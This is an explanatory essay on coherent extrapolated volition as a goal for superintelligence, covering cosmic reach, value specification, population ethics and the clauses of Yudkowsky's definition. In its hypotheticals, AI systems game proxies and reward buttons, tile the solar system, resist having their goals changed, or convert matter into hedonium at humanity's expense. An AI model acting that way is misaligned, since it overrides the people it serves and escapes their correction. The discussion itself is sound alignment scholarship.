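# Coherent extrapolated volition and the difficulty of optimising the whole future for human values

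## Background: the reachable future and the choice of a goal for a superintelligence

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposed goal for a superintelligence, a machine whose general intellectual abilities far exceed those of humans. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that such a machine should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought better and had matured together. CEV answers a question that comes up only if a machine might one day have more influence over the long-run future than all living people combined, and most of the proposal's odd features come from taking that possibility seriously.

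### The situation the problem assumes

Yudkowsky's later paper with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, describes two ways in which a superintelligence might come about. The first is the "intelligence explosion". I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an AI able to understand its own design could produce a better successor, which could in turn produce a better one, and so on. The second is to run a mind faster. The fastest neurons fire about a thousand times a second, and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at a half-millionth of the speed of light, so it seems physically possible for a brain to compute a million times faster than ours. A human mind sped up by that much would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds.

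In a book chapter on the same idea, Muehlhauser and Helm worry that an AI so much more powerful than humans might be impossible to stop, and that the result could be disastrous if its goals differed from ours.

The goal people first give a superintelligence may not still matter later on. Ray Kurzweil argued in 2005 that nobody can control intelligence, because a clever enough system will get round any barrier. Bostrom and Yudkowsky reply that being able to rewrite oneself is different from wanting to. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he can see that people would probably die and he does not now want that. By the same reasoning, a self-modifying AI would protect whatever goal it began with, good or bad. The argument makes this likely at best, since it applies to a mind with a settled goal and enough foresight to see what the pill does. A system with muddled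 or conflicting drives might change its goals a good deal. But if the argument holds, a choice that a few programmers make early on could govern what happens for a very long time.

### How much future there is

It could also govern what happens across a very large region of space. Nothing travels faster than light, so an event can affect only the places and times that a light signal leaving it could reach. Physicists call this region the event's future light cone. Ours contains everything that events here and now could still affect.

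The gaps between groups of galaxies are growing at an accelerating rate, so light that leaves today will never reach the more distant groups. If space did not expand, the cone would eventually take in any given galaxy. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculates that light emitted at the Big Bang could eventually reach galaxies that are now 62.9 billion light years away. It has already covered 46.4 billion of that, which leaves 16.5 billion light years for a signal sent today. Ord calls the sphere of that radius the affectable universe. It holds about 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5% of those we can now observe, and on average about three more become unreachable every year. Astronomers call its boundary the event horizon. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), like Ord, places it at a redshift of about 1.8 (redshift measures how much expansion has stretched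 the light from a distant object).

Spacecraft would travel less far than light. A civilisation that can sustain a fraction *f* of light speed has *f* times the reach of light and therefore *f*³ times the volume, so at a tenth of light speed it could reach only a thousandth of the matter. These figures all assume the standard cosmological model, in which dark energy of constant density drives the accelerating expansion. Ord warns that the limits will need recalculating if the expansion does not keep accelerating.

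In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people a small part of this region could support. He took the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, to contain roughly 10¹³ stars, and assumed that an average star could support 10¹⁰ people. On these figures, the supercluster could support 10²³ biological humans, and each second of delay in settling it loses more than ten trillion potential lives. The number of people per star is only an assumption, but Bostrom remarks that the exact numbers matter less than the fact that they are huge.

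Bostrom and Ord both conclude that numbers like these do not call for haste, though they seem to. Bostrom calculates that a utilitarian should accept a delay of over ten million years to reduce the risk of extinction or permanent ruin by one percentage point. Ord's version bears more directly on the choice of a goal. A year of delay loses about one part in five billion of the affectable universe, so improving the quality of what our civilisation accomplishes in each galaxy by one part in five billion would make up for it. If that is right, we have time to think about what the future should contain, and very good reason to do so.

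The sums are persuasive if one thinks that additional good lives make an outcome better and that a life in a billion years counts for as much as a life now. Bostrom shows that one can relax both conditions somewhat. On a person-affecting view, however, our obligations are mainly to people who exist or will exist, and it is no loss if other possible people never live. Someone who holds this view still has reason to care about the goal of a machine that nobody can stop, because of the people who would have to live with it, but the number of galaxies adds little to that reason.

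Distance also makes errors harder to notice. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculated that if a civilisation expands at more than about 26% of light speed, most of the volume it ends up occupying will never be able to signal the home galaxy. Nobody at home would learn how the civilisation's goal had worked out in those regions.

### Utility functions, proxies and targets

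To discuss a machine's goal precisely, researchers use a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. For example, someone looking for a flat might score each one on rent, light and the walk to work, then add up the points. That scoring rule is a small utility function. Optimisation is the search for outcomes that score high. The flat-hunter optimises weakly if they view only two flats, and would optimise much harder if they could inspect every flat in the city and also knock down walls to improve them.

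A proxy is a measurable or programmable stand-in for what somebody values. Schools want children to learn but measure exam marks, which a pupil can raise by cramming from past papers without learning much. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, programmers train an AI to make humans smile. The AI may acquire a utility function that tiny smiley faces satisfy just as well, and then cover the solar system with them. In another, an AI's goal is reward from a button that users press when the AI pleases them. It may fill the solar system with ever-larger stored numbers that represent total reward.

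An alignment target is what people want an AI to pursue, as distinct from the method of making it do so. Yudkowsky compares the difference to that between explaining why you want to fly to London and explaining a Boeing 747. CEV is a target, and in his 2004 paper Yudkowsky describes what he wanted at the time and warns readers that he leaves out how to achieve it.

### Choosing a goal and making a machine pursue it

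Yudkowsky divided the work into three tasks and ranked them by difficulty. He thought that keeping a well-specified goal stable while a machine rewrites itself was relatively straightforward in theory. Choosing the goal, or "something nice to do with the AI", came about midway. The hardest task was designing a framework for the machine's goal that would not automatically wipe out the human species, which he illustrated with the smiley faces and the reward button. He offered this ranking as a judgement and did not argue for it at length.

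He did argue that people spend too much time on the middle task. Without a technical solution, it makes no difference what the designer of a superintelligence wants. When people asked him what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI, he answered that it would tile the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an. The terrorist and the well-meaning academic would fail in the same way, because neither would know how to make the machine do what they meant. He also thought debates about goals were dangerously enjoyable. Members of his mailing list who wanted to argue about what CEV would decide first had to donate $10 to his institute for every 48 hours of argument.

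A project can solve every technical problem and still fail because it chose the wrong goal. Yudkowsky compares this to revolutions, and says that most of those that win power go on to wreak havoc. He also cites the story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect human life and prevent pain and distress exactly as instructed, but with no regard for liberty.

The two problems are also less separate than they appear in his list. Someone who trains an AI on smiles presumably chose them because a camera can detect smiles but not happiness, so the limits of the method have already shaped the target. A more demanding target, in turn, requires a better method. According to Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, CEV is far too challenging for a first attempt, and the first advanced AI should probably carry out limited tasks that people set.

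### What the ancient Greeks should have done

The most direct way to choose a goal is to write down what one values. Yudkowsky had a low opinion of this, and he put one of his reasons in terms of a utility function. Suppose that human values were a sum of many parts,

*U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x)*,

where the 245 merely stands for "hundreds". A programmer who manages to transfer ten of them will get rough copies, *V₁* to *V₁₀*, each a little off from the original, and nothing whatever for the remaining 235. The machine will then disregard everything in the remainder, as the robots in the story disregard liberty. (Yudkowsky adds that human psychology does not run on utility functions at all, so that even the form of the list is somewhat wrong.)

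A longer list would not fix this if some of the items on it were mistakes, as a thought experiment about ancient Greece illustrates. In Arbital's version, if the Greeks had invented superintelligence and given it their own values, they would have programmed it to optimise for glorious deaths in battle. Bostrom and Yudkowsky use a better documented difference, which is that the ancient Greeks thought slavery acceptable. By the argument about Gandhi's pill, the machine would go on serving those values indefinitely, and later generations would be unable to change them. It would be strange if ours were the first generation whose values needed no correction. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that people in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries still disagreed about whether women should have the vote.

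The example relies on a belief in moral progress. A reader who thinks that values change without getting better or worse can agree that we would hate the Greeks' future and add that they would hate ours. That reader still has a weaker reason to worry, because individual Greeks changed their minds too, and a fixed goal would have held them to opinions they might have given up.

Telling the machine to "change and grow" would not have helped the Greeks, because not every change is an improvement. "Do what is right" seems a more promising instruction. *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence* (Bostrom, 2006) observes that a superintelligence could surpass humans at ethics to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking well. But the programmers have to give the machine a question it can compute, and the word "right" does not specify one. If they cannot say anything about what it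 means, they have no grounds for denying that a machine that calculates how to make the most paperclips is computing rightness. Nor could the Greeks simply have asked for a forecast of what people would believe a thousand years later. The machine's own actions would affect those beliefs, and if it did nothing, people might by then have ruined their minds while trying to improve them.

Arbital's answer is to describe what makes a change of mind an improvement without saying where it should lead. People may change their moral beliefs because they learn new facts, consider more arguments, or understand themselves better. The Greeks could have told the machine to work out what they would want after such changes, and to act on that. Giving an AI a procedure for finding out what to value, instead of a list of values, is called indirect normativity, and CEV is one such procedure.

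Coherent extrapolated volition is appealing partly because people who disagree about the answer may accept the same procedure for finding it. Two honest physicists might disagree about the mass of the electron, one putting it at 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and the other at 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴. Neither would let the other program his figure into an AI, and neither would be satisfied with a compromise figure. But they could agree to have the AI weigh the evidence by the rules of probability, since each would expect to be proved right. The analogy is imperfect because electrons do have a mass, while many people doubt that moral questions have answers in that sense. The Arbital entry also acknowledges that different people probably do not all share the same implicit moral question.

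Designers who rely on a procedure are still making a choice. "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," Yudkowsky writes, and a Greek who prized courage above reflection could fairly ask why the outcome should depend on reflection. Suppose the Greeks built a machine that followed such a procedure, looked at the future it was about to bring about, and found no glorious deaths in it. They would be horrified and tempted to override the machine, and overriding it would mean going back to their old values. If they refused to look, to avoid that temptation, they might miss an obvious fault that led the machine to turn them into paperclips.

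Whether CEV would have served the Greeks, or could serve anyone now, depends on the answers to three questions. What exactly should the machine work out, and what should it then do with everything in reach? Why do even CEV's advocates think it so much harder to attempt safely than a limited task? And does a question like "what would humanity want?" have one definite answer, several, or none?

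## What "optimise the future for human values" could mean

People who discuss superintelligence often describe the aim as optimising the future for human values. Two people can accept that description and still want very different machines, because they may disagree about which values count, what those values are about, how good an outcome has to be, and how far from Earth the machine should act.

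We can test all four by asking what a superintelligence should do in a lifeless galaxy of ten billion stars, several billion light years away. Fast enough spacecraft could reach it, and nobody alive has any wishes about it. On Bostrom's assumption of 10¹⁰ people per star, it could support 10²⁰ people.

### Which values

The plainest reading of "human values" is present preferences, meaning whatever people want now. Nobody has preferences about the galaxy, so a machine may give every use of it the same score, even though people who have never thought about the galaxy are not indifferent to it in that way. The machine could then treat the galaxy as raw material for anything that people do care about, however slightly. If enough people mildly like the idea of a monument to their football club, the machine could build monuments out of ten billion stars.

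A list of wishes is an incomplete record of what people care about. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, point out that preferences depend on how we currently understand our options, and that goals are often only strategies for serving some value. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria for choosing that are "not merely instrumental". Someone who picks a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may want it to be open and to be quiet enough for a proper talk, but only the wish for quiet reflects something they cherish. In this sense people do have values that bear on the galaxy, such as a dislike of cruelty or waste. These values can still conflict, since someone who hates waste may want the galaxy settled and someone who loves wilderness may want it left alone.

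Idealised preferences, which CEV relies on, are what people would want after some improvement, such as learning more facts or reflecting for longer. Idealisation can produce wishes where there were none, which is its great advantage when deciding what to do with the galaxy, but it makes the machine's task harder. *What is narrow value learning?* points out that we have not even developed the criteria by which we would judge situations that humans have never met. The machine would have to work out which opinion people would form about them, and that may depend on how they went about forming it.

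The remaining option is moral truth, if there is any. Moral realists think some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, so they can hold that there is a right thing to do with the galaxy even though nobody has a wish about it. In an essay on whether humans should eventually hand control to AIs, Forethought worries that a future close to our current values might miss almost all the value it could have had. But it also worries that moral truths that AIs discovered might be so strange that acting on them would be bad by our current values.

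### What the values are about

Suppose the designers have settled whose judgement to follow. They still need to know what makes a future good, and there are several candidates.

If only experiences matter, an outcome is good to the extent that the lives in it feel good. The machine should then fill the galaxy with whatever experiences feel best, and the beings who have them need not be much like us. A computer that ran the same blissful minute over and over might be as good as a civilisation, or better.

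Another view values wishes coming true, whether or not anyone feels the difference. Nobody lives in the galaxy, so there are no local wishes to satisfy. If creating people and then satisfying their wishes counts as an improvement, the method that uses the fewest resources is to create 10²⁰ people who want very little. If it doesn't count, the only wishes left to consider are those of people elsewhere who have never thought about the galaxy.

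Someone who values achievements will care about what people do in the future, such as proving theorems or raising children. They would be disappointed by a galaxy full of contented people who achieve little. It is less clear how much an achievement is worth when a superintelligence could have done the same thing in a second.

Finally, one might value whole histories, so that a future's worth depends on the order of events and how they came about. Suppose settlers chose to move to one part of the galaxy and built cities there, while a machine grew identical cities elsewhere, along with their inhabitants. The two sets of cities would look the same in a snapshot, but many people would think one history better. A goal of this kind is hard to teach by example. *What Values May an AI Learn?* suggests that as an AI becomes superintelligent, its values may shift to preferences over entire histories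 of the universe, and that it is unclear how training in helpfulness would carry over to those preferences.

### Total and average welfare

People who agree about what makes a life go well still have to decide how to add lives up. Suppose welfare measures how well a life goes for the person living it, with zero for a life neither worth having nor worth avoiding. In world A, ten billion people live at welfare 100 and the rest of the galaxy is empty. In world B, people use every resource to increase the population, and 10²⁰ people live at welfare 1. World C has the same ten billion people as world A at welfare 100, plus 10²⁰ people across the galaxy at welfare 99.

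| World | People | Welfare of each | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10¹⁰ | 100 | 10¹² | 100 |
| B | 10²⁰ | 1 | 10²⁰ | 1 |
| C | 10¹⁰ and 10²⁰ | 100 and 99 | about 9.9 × 10²¹ | about 99 |

B has a hundred million times the total welfare of A, but only a hundredth of the average. A machine that maximised total welfare would turn A into B if it could not bring about C. Most people recoil from that, because lives in B are only just worth living. A defender of maximising total welfare can answer that those lives are still worth living, and that nobody has reliable intuitions about a number like 10²⁰.

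The average also has an awkward consequence, because C comes out worse than A even though the original ten billion lose nothing and every newcomer has an excellent life. A machine that maximised the average would therefore leave the galaxy empty unless the settlers could be at least as well off as everyone else. And if the average covers everyone who has ever lived, the case for settling the galaxy depends partly on how well the ancient Greeks lived, which seems irrelevant.

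On the person-affecting view described earlier, nothing is lost if the extra 10²⁰ people never exist. Someone who holds this view would consider A and C about equally good, and would reject B if it required the original ten billion to fall to welfare 1.

Designers who cannot decide between the total and the average would not settle the matter by adding the raw numbers together, because an average of 100 is negligible beside a total of 10²⁰. They would first have to choose how many units of one are worth a unit of the other, which is the original disagreement. This disagreement seldom matters much in ordinary life because few of our decisions change the number of people by a factor of ten billion, but a decision about the galaxy could.

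### How much is enough

Strictly, "optimise" means choosing the outcome *x* with the highest utility *U(x)*. A weaker goal is to reach any outcome where *U(x)* is above some level *g* that counts as good. A still weaker goal is for the machine to keep *U(x)* above a much lower level *d*, where outcomes below *d* include disasters such as extinction and mass suffering.

The three instructions have very different consequences for the galaxy. A machine seeking the best outcome cannot ignore its ten billion stars, since it could almost certainly use them to improve the result. If the aim is a future that is good enough, which is what CEV leans towards, the machine may leave the galaxy for later or never touch it. If the aim is only to avoid disaster, the machine needs to make sure that nothing terrible happens there.

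Lower standards also require less knowledge of human values. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in a talk that avoiding disaster takes only a minimal grasp of what people want. Knowing that people would rather not die does not require a theory of population ethics (the study of how to compare futures with different people or numbers of people in them). People with different theories may also accept the same outcome even though none of them thinks it best. If a few billion people settled the galaxy and lived very good lives, someone who wants to maximise total welfare would think the galaxy should hold far more people, but might still agree that this is a good future.

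We still need some view about values to say where the thresholds *g* and *d* lie. Someone who believes that an empty galaxy wastes 10²⁰ good lives may want to call it a disaster, and then even the most modest instruction becomes very demanding.

### Asking the machine to do what is right

Designers who believe in moral truth might instead tell the machine to find out what is right and do it. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, calls this "moral rightness" and compares it with CEV. The designers would not need to be sure that moral realism is true, because they could tell the machine to switch to CEV or shut down if it concluded that there were no suitable moral truths.

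Bostrom sees several advantages in telling the machine to do what is morally right instead of following CEV. Anyone who specifies CEV has to say how much agreement it requires, how easily a majority can overrule a minority, what sort of society people are assumed to mature in, and whose wishes to include. The goal of doing what is morally right seems to require none of these choices. It would also direct the machine to act well even if humanity's extrapolated wishes turned out to be odious, which Bostrom considers a real possibility.

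One objection is that philosophers have argued since antiquity about what "morally right" means, and a machine built on a mistaken analysis could do great wrong. Bostrom thinks this gives CEV little advantage, because nobody can write "more the people we wished we were" in code either. Under either proposal, the machine might first learn language as well as an adult, and then work out what the proposal's phrase means.

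Haggstrom's more serious worry, in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014), is that the machine would succeed in doing what is morally right, and that this would be dreadful for us. In his example, morality requires the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering, and every creature that can feel suffers more than it enjoys. The best possible balance is then zero, with no such creatures alive, so a machine that acted on this morality would try to exterminate them all. Most people say they are fairly happy, but Haggstrom sees no reason why evolution could not have left us mistaken about that.

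Bostrom's second proposal, "moral permissibility", is meant to be less demanding than his first. The machine would do what CEV favours, so long as this is morally permissible, and would shut down in a controlled way if morality turned out to be an illusion or if we were deeply confused about the instruction. How much room this leaves for our wishes depends on which moral theory is true. There is plenty if an act is permissible whenever it respects a few basic constraints, but there may be none if only the best act is permissible, in which case the second proposal is hardly less demanding than the first.

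He illustrates the danger with hedonistic consequentialism, the theory that an act is right if and only if no other available act would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. If this theory is true, the machine might convert everything in reach into "hedonium", matter organised to generate as much pleasure as possible. Human brains do not generate pleasure efficiently, so we would probably all die.

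Bostrom would rather make an exception for the Milky Way. The machine could turn about a hundred billion other galaxies into hedonium and keep ours for humans and other animals, who might flourish there for billions of years. (Ord later estimated that only about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, but one galaxy is a tiny share of those too.) Bostrom admits that this choice does not give morality absolute priority, but he thinks it is consistent with giving morality great weight.

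Haggstrom disputes that last claim. He argues that the other galaxies are irrelevant to the choice because the two plans differ only in what happens in the Milky Way. There, Bostrom might be choosing 10²⁴ thriving beings over 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. If the theory is true, Haggstrom argues, this would be far worse than every other wrong committed on Earth, and pointing to the other galaxies would excuse it no better than pointing to the billions of people still alive would excuse a murder. Bostrom measures the loss as a share of what is possible, while Haggstrom measures it as an amount. The amount is surely the right measure for a theory that adds up pleasure, so Haggstrom seems to be right on this narrow point. But he shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve. Both take the theory seriously yet balk at what it requires, which may show a limit to their devotion to morality or may be a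 reason to doubt the theory.

By the same arithmetic, different moral views could each have billions of distant galaxies to themselves, but this is an easy compromise only if people do not mind what happens elsewhere. A reader gave a counterexample in a comment on *Superintelligence 24* (Grace, 2015), a reading-group guide to part of Bostrom's book. If one group fills its galaxies with noble struggle that involves more suffering than happiness, someone who thinks preventing suffering comes first will object, however far away it is.

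Grace doubts that designers need to decide about morality in advance. If people care about objective morality, a machine that follows their extrapolated wishes will investigate what it is and take it into account. That seems right, but following those wishes could still differ from doing what is morally right if people would not care enough about morality. In that case, Grace asks whether an objective morality that we don't care about would be relevant. A convinced moral realist will say it would, because on that view wrong acts stay wrong even when nobody minds them any more. Bostrom also considers leaving the whole choice to the machine by telling it to do whatever we would have had most reason to ask of it. But some philosophers hold that we always have most reason to do what is morally best. If they are correct, this instruction is equivalent to telling the machine to do what is morally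 right, and it carries the same risk to everyone within the machine's reach.

### How far the machine should act

Christiano's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, on Arbital, describes two extremes of what it could mean for an AI to learn what someone wants.

In the most ambitious version, the AI learns a person's preferences about very long-term outcomes. It could keep pursuing them if the person died tomorrow, and if humanity disappeared it could rebuild the kind of civilisation we would have wanted. Over months or years it might do things the person would never have thought of doing, because they serve what the person really wants. In the narrowest version, the AI learns that its user is trying to arrange an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or to fix a bug without introducing new ones. It may correct mistakes the user would recognise as mistakes, but it does not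 replace the user's plans with radically different ones.

Deciding what to do with the galaxy is a problem for ambitious value learning because the AI would have to know how its user compares a small happy population with a huge one, and which kinds of creatures the user cares about. People give inconsistent answers even to much simpler questions, such as how to weigh their own welfare against that of others. Christiano doubts that there is a unified notion of "what I want" in many of these cases, and thinks it is unclear how to solve the problem even with unlimited computing power.

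A narrow learner does not have to consider what to do with the galaxy until somebody asks. Christiano acknowledges that this may not be enough, because a sufficiently clever machine could make much better long-term plans than humans can, and people will eventually want to use them. But he argues that the narrow approach goes further than it first appears to, because people have some fairly clear intermediate goals. They want to stay in control of their AIs, gain resources, and better understand the world and their own wishes. A machine could use its full abilities to pursue these goals without knowing what the resources are ultimately for. For example, it could secure the galaxy and leave it unused until people had decided what to do with it.

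Narrow learning might also help them to do so. A machine that understood what a person was trying to do while deliberating could point out errors, and we could then define a good outcome as one the person would judge good after long deliberation. This brings narrow learning closer to idealised preferences, though the person still does much of the work. Alternatively, people with capable assistants might form and carry out sophisticated plans of their own. Christiano expects effective narrow learning to make superintelligent systems considerably easier to control, but concedes that nobody understands the connection very well.

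A machine that only has to understand a narrow range of things can still have enormous effects. Securing ten billion stars for later use prevents everyone else from using them, and someone who wanted the galaxy left as wilderness might object to the fleet that secures them, even before the stars are used.

### Trying to do what the operator wants

Christiano also uses "aligned" in a sense that leaves out the choice of values. An AI is aligned with its operator, the person it works for, if it is trying to do what that person wants. In his interview with Filan (2021), he calls this intent alignment. It concerns the AI's motives, so an aligned AI may still lack knowledge or skill. If you want pears and your assistant buys apples because it believes you want apples, it is aligned but mistaken. It would be misaligned if it knew you wanted pears and bought apples for reasons of its own.

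This definition separates the problem of getting a machine to try to help its operator from the problem of deciding what would be good. An AI could be aligned whether its operator wants help with dinner or with a plan for every reachable galaxy. But if a machine is badly wrong about what its operator wants and acts vigorously on the error, it may be hard to say whether it is still trying to help or pursuing something else.

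Klingefjord and colleagues accept that aligning a machine with its operator may avert the most severe risks, but they argue that this is not enough for good outcomes. Some operators intend harm, and others cause it unintentionally, especially when they compete. If a party worker asks an AI to win votes, pressure from rival parties may lead the AI to develop campaigns so persuasive that they damage everyone's ability to think about politics, even though each party's AI is doing what its operator wanted. Similarly, if two operators with perfectly aligned machines both wanted the distant galaxy, the one with the faster fleet would get it.

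## How coherent extrapolated volition is defined

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky starts from a mistake in which the helper understands the request but the person making it is wrong about the facts. This differs from misunderstanding a wish, as an assistant does when buying apples for someone who wants pears.

### Fred and the two boxes

Fred wants a diamond, and exactly one of two boxes, A and B, contains one. He guesses A and asks a helper for that box. The helper knows the diamond is in B. Fred has decided to take box A, but in a sense he also wants box B. Yudkowsky calls this second want Fred's volition, meaning what Fred would choose if he knew more and reflected better.

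Yudkowsky lists several things the helper could do: advise Fred to ask for box B, open both boxes, hand over B unasked, move the diamond into A while Fred isn't looking, destroy A with a flamethrower, or let Fred make his mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time. The helper cannot choose among these just from knowing that Fred wants the diamond.

Yudkowsky gives four reasons why simply handing Fred box A would not be helpful. Fred will be disappointed when he opens it. We can predict that he will look back and wish he had chosen B. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along, and named A only because he guessed the diamond was there. And he would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was. These reasons do not always apply together. If a drug made Fred delighted with an empty box, he would feel neither disappointment nor regret, but he would still have chosen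 B if he had known the facts. CEV relies mainly on what people would choose if they were better informed, though Yudkowsky also often appeals to predictable regret.

The case gets harder if Fred is a hunter-gatherer and the question is how to program a superintelligence. Fred would need years of education before he could answer. He would have to learn new skills and face moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask, and chance events along the way might lead him to write quite different programs. Fred today might not recognise any of the people he could become. Still, some of his current wishes already apply. He doesn't know what a paperclip is, but he would not want anyone to build a machine that turned the solar system into paperclips.

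The machine cannot observe a person's volition directly, so it needs a procedure for estimating it, which Yudkowsky calls a "dynamic". The dynamic starts from a model of Fred's mind and whatever else the machine knows, and ends with an estimate of what Fred would want. A dynamic can estimate this badly. For example, a program could simulate replacing Fred with a potted plant and infer his wishes from the movement of its leaves.

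A good procedure would approximate the opinion Fred would give if somebody actually improved his mind by adding knowledge, having him think for a year, or letting him grow up for another fifty years. The machine would estimate this opinion without doing any of these things to Fred. But a detailed enough model of him might itself be a conscious person. Yudkowsky suggests that the machine may have to avoid such models, and admits that this could make its predictions less accurate or bias them.

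### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky used three quantities to describe how reliable an extrapolation is. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them once he had worked out more of the theory.

Spread is unpredictability. If there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, and nobody can narrow it down further, your volition about the banana has spread. Muddle is self-contradiction. If you won't want the banana once you have it, but will complain indignantly if you don't get it, your volition is muddled.

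Distance measures how hard it would be to explain your volition to you as you are now. At short distance, you would readily agree once you heard the explanation, as Fred would about box B. At medium distance, you would need extended education and argument, after which the conclusion would seem obvious in retrospect. At long distance, you would find the conclusion incomprehensible. Distance and spread can vary separately, so distance can be great even when spread is small. For example, it might be quite certain that everyone who learned enough would reach some conclusion that nobody alive could follow.

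Yudkowsky recommends that people stay at short distance with one another. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should accept that, because we extrapolate one another badly and have a strong evolved tendency to interfere in other people's lives for their own good. He allows for exceptions such as parents and children. But he thinks the rule is wrong for a genie, because a genie that warned Fred that his wish would kill him, and then granted it because Fred told it to stop answering back, would not be helping him.

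The proposal relies heavily on this difference between friends and genies. We distrust a politician who claims to know what Fred really wants because politicians often judge this badly and have interests of their own. A superintelligence could be far better at predicting people and could lack such interests, but its designers would have to make both true. Until they did, Fred would have the same reasons to distrust the machine.

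### The clauses of the definition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Update to Friendly AI theory*, first called the proposal "Collective Volition" and described it as his latest thinking on what a Friendly AI, his term for a superintelligence that is good for people, should do. In his full definition, which he calls poetic, humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what we would wish if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were, and had grown up farther together. Under this definition, the machine should act where the extrapolation converges and people's wishes cohere, and it should extrapolate and interpret those wishes as we would want it to.

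"Knew more" covers Fred's mistake about the boxes. It is harder to apply if Fred refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, and refuses to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but would still be indignant to find box A empty. Yudkowsky would then call Fred's volition muddled.

"Thought faster" applies when people have the facts but have not worked out what follows from them. Suppose you plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, you would see and prefer an elegant method that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky extends this clause to thinking more cleverly as well as for longer.

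The clause about being "more the people we wished we were" concerns character. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to murder Steve and says his reason is that Steve hurts people. The machine inspects Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and has invented the justification. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a reason to kill, and that he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. Such beings are a myth of his people, but he would still wish to be free of hatred after learning this, and the wish would grow stronger over the years. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified that he had ever wanted to kill him. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition, and classes this as a medium-distance extrapolation.

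The example favours the proposal because Fred already wishes he were a better person. Someone who admired ruthlessness and wished he were more ruthless would become worse under the same clause. Yudkowsky hopes that most people's ideals are kinder than their conduct, and he distinguishes what is "human" from what is "humane", by which he means what humans wish they were. He admits that only intuition supports this hope.

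This clause can also make a person harder or easier to predict. If you haven't decided what kind of person to become, that uncertainty may affect millions of later choices. But you might be torn now between living in Detroit and Salt Lake City, while a nicer version of you would predictably move to Australia.

The definition includes "had grown up farther together" because people influence one another's opinions. A machine that ignored this influence would predict people badly and would miss the ways company makes them nicer. Company can also make people nastier, and Yudkowsky suggests that extrapolated humanity might judge some influences not worth including, such as whatever trash-talk television show would appeal to people most. This makes the definition partly circular, because the improved people's judgement helps to decide how to improve them.

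The extrapolation is required to converge because of spread, which is unpredictability in its results. Some of humanity's possible futures depend on decisions people have not yet made, and where the machine can't predict those decisions, it should leave the options open and wait.

"Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" gives people some say over what counts as part of them. The machine would check whether a person wants a particular desire included in their volition before working out what that volition favours. A smoker might want it to disregard the craving for cigarettes. "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" goes further and allows the procedure to rewrite or replace itself.

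### Why coherence is not a vote

The remaining clause requires people's wishes to cohere, which turns billions of separate volitions into something a machine could act on. Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement between many people's extrapolated volitions, where those volitions are neither muddled nor spread out and strong disagreement does not counter them. Coherence increases as more people agree, feel more strongly, or hold a more settled philosophy. Opposition reduces it, but muddled opposition reduces it less.

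A majority may therefore lose. Yudkowsky says that a strong, unmuddled preference among 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference among 60%. He gives no formula, so the weights in this example are invented. In a population of 100, 60 people favour a change with strength 1, which is halved because their preference is muddled. Ten people clearly oppose it with strength 8, and the other 30 do not care. If the weights are simply added, the change has 30 in favour and 80 against, so the majority loses.

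Support = 60 × 1 × 0.5 = 30

Opposition = 10 × 8 = 80

The change fails even though its supporters outnumber its opponents by six to one. If the ten opponents felt only a quarter as strongly, their weight would be 20, less than the supporters' 30. The change might still fail, because Yudkowsky thinks it should be easier to counter coherence than to create it. If support had to weigh twice as much as opposition, for example, the supporters would need a weight of 40.

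The result of this sum depends on the weights. The designers would have to decide how much muddle reduces a wish's weight and how large a margin to require. They would also need a way to compare the strength of different people's feelings, since those who express themselves more forcefully do not necessarily care more.

Coherence also limits what the machine should do. In Arbital's example, nearly all extrapolated humans might agree that they do not want a machine to turn them into paperclips, but still disagree about the best pizza toppings. The machine should then protect everyone from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with the toppings. CEV can work without anyone resolving the disagreement about pizza, but it would be much more serious if people's extrapolated wishes failed to cohere about anything important.

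### Why "stop" needs less agreement than "do this"

Yudkowsky suggests that the machine should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. In his example, there is an 80% probability that our very distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons that nobody alive today can understand. That may be a poor reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

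He reasons that a command closes off more of the future than a prohibition does. If there are a thousand possible futures, ruling out one leaves 999 that people can still choose among later, while steering humanity into one rules out the other 999. A mistaken command therefore removes far more options than a mistaken prohibition. Distance and spread make mistakes in the extrapolation more likely, so they should weaken commands faster than they weaken prohibitions.

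One could turn any command into a prohibition by forbidding every alternative. Yudkowsky's version of the rule resists this because it depends on how narrow a range of futures the machine avoids or aims at, and 999 forbidden futures are not a narrow range. But how wide a range seems depends on how one divides up the possible futures, and no division is given in advance.

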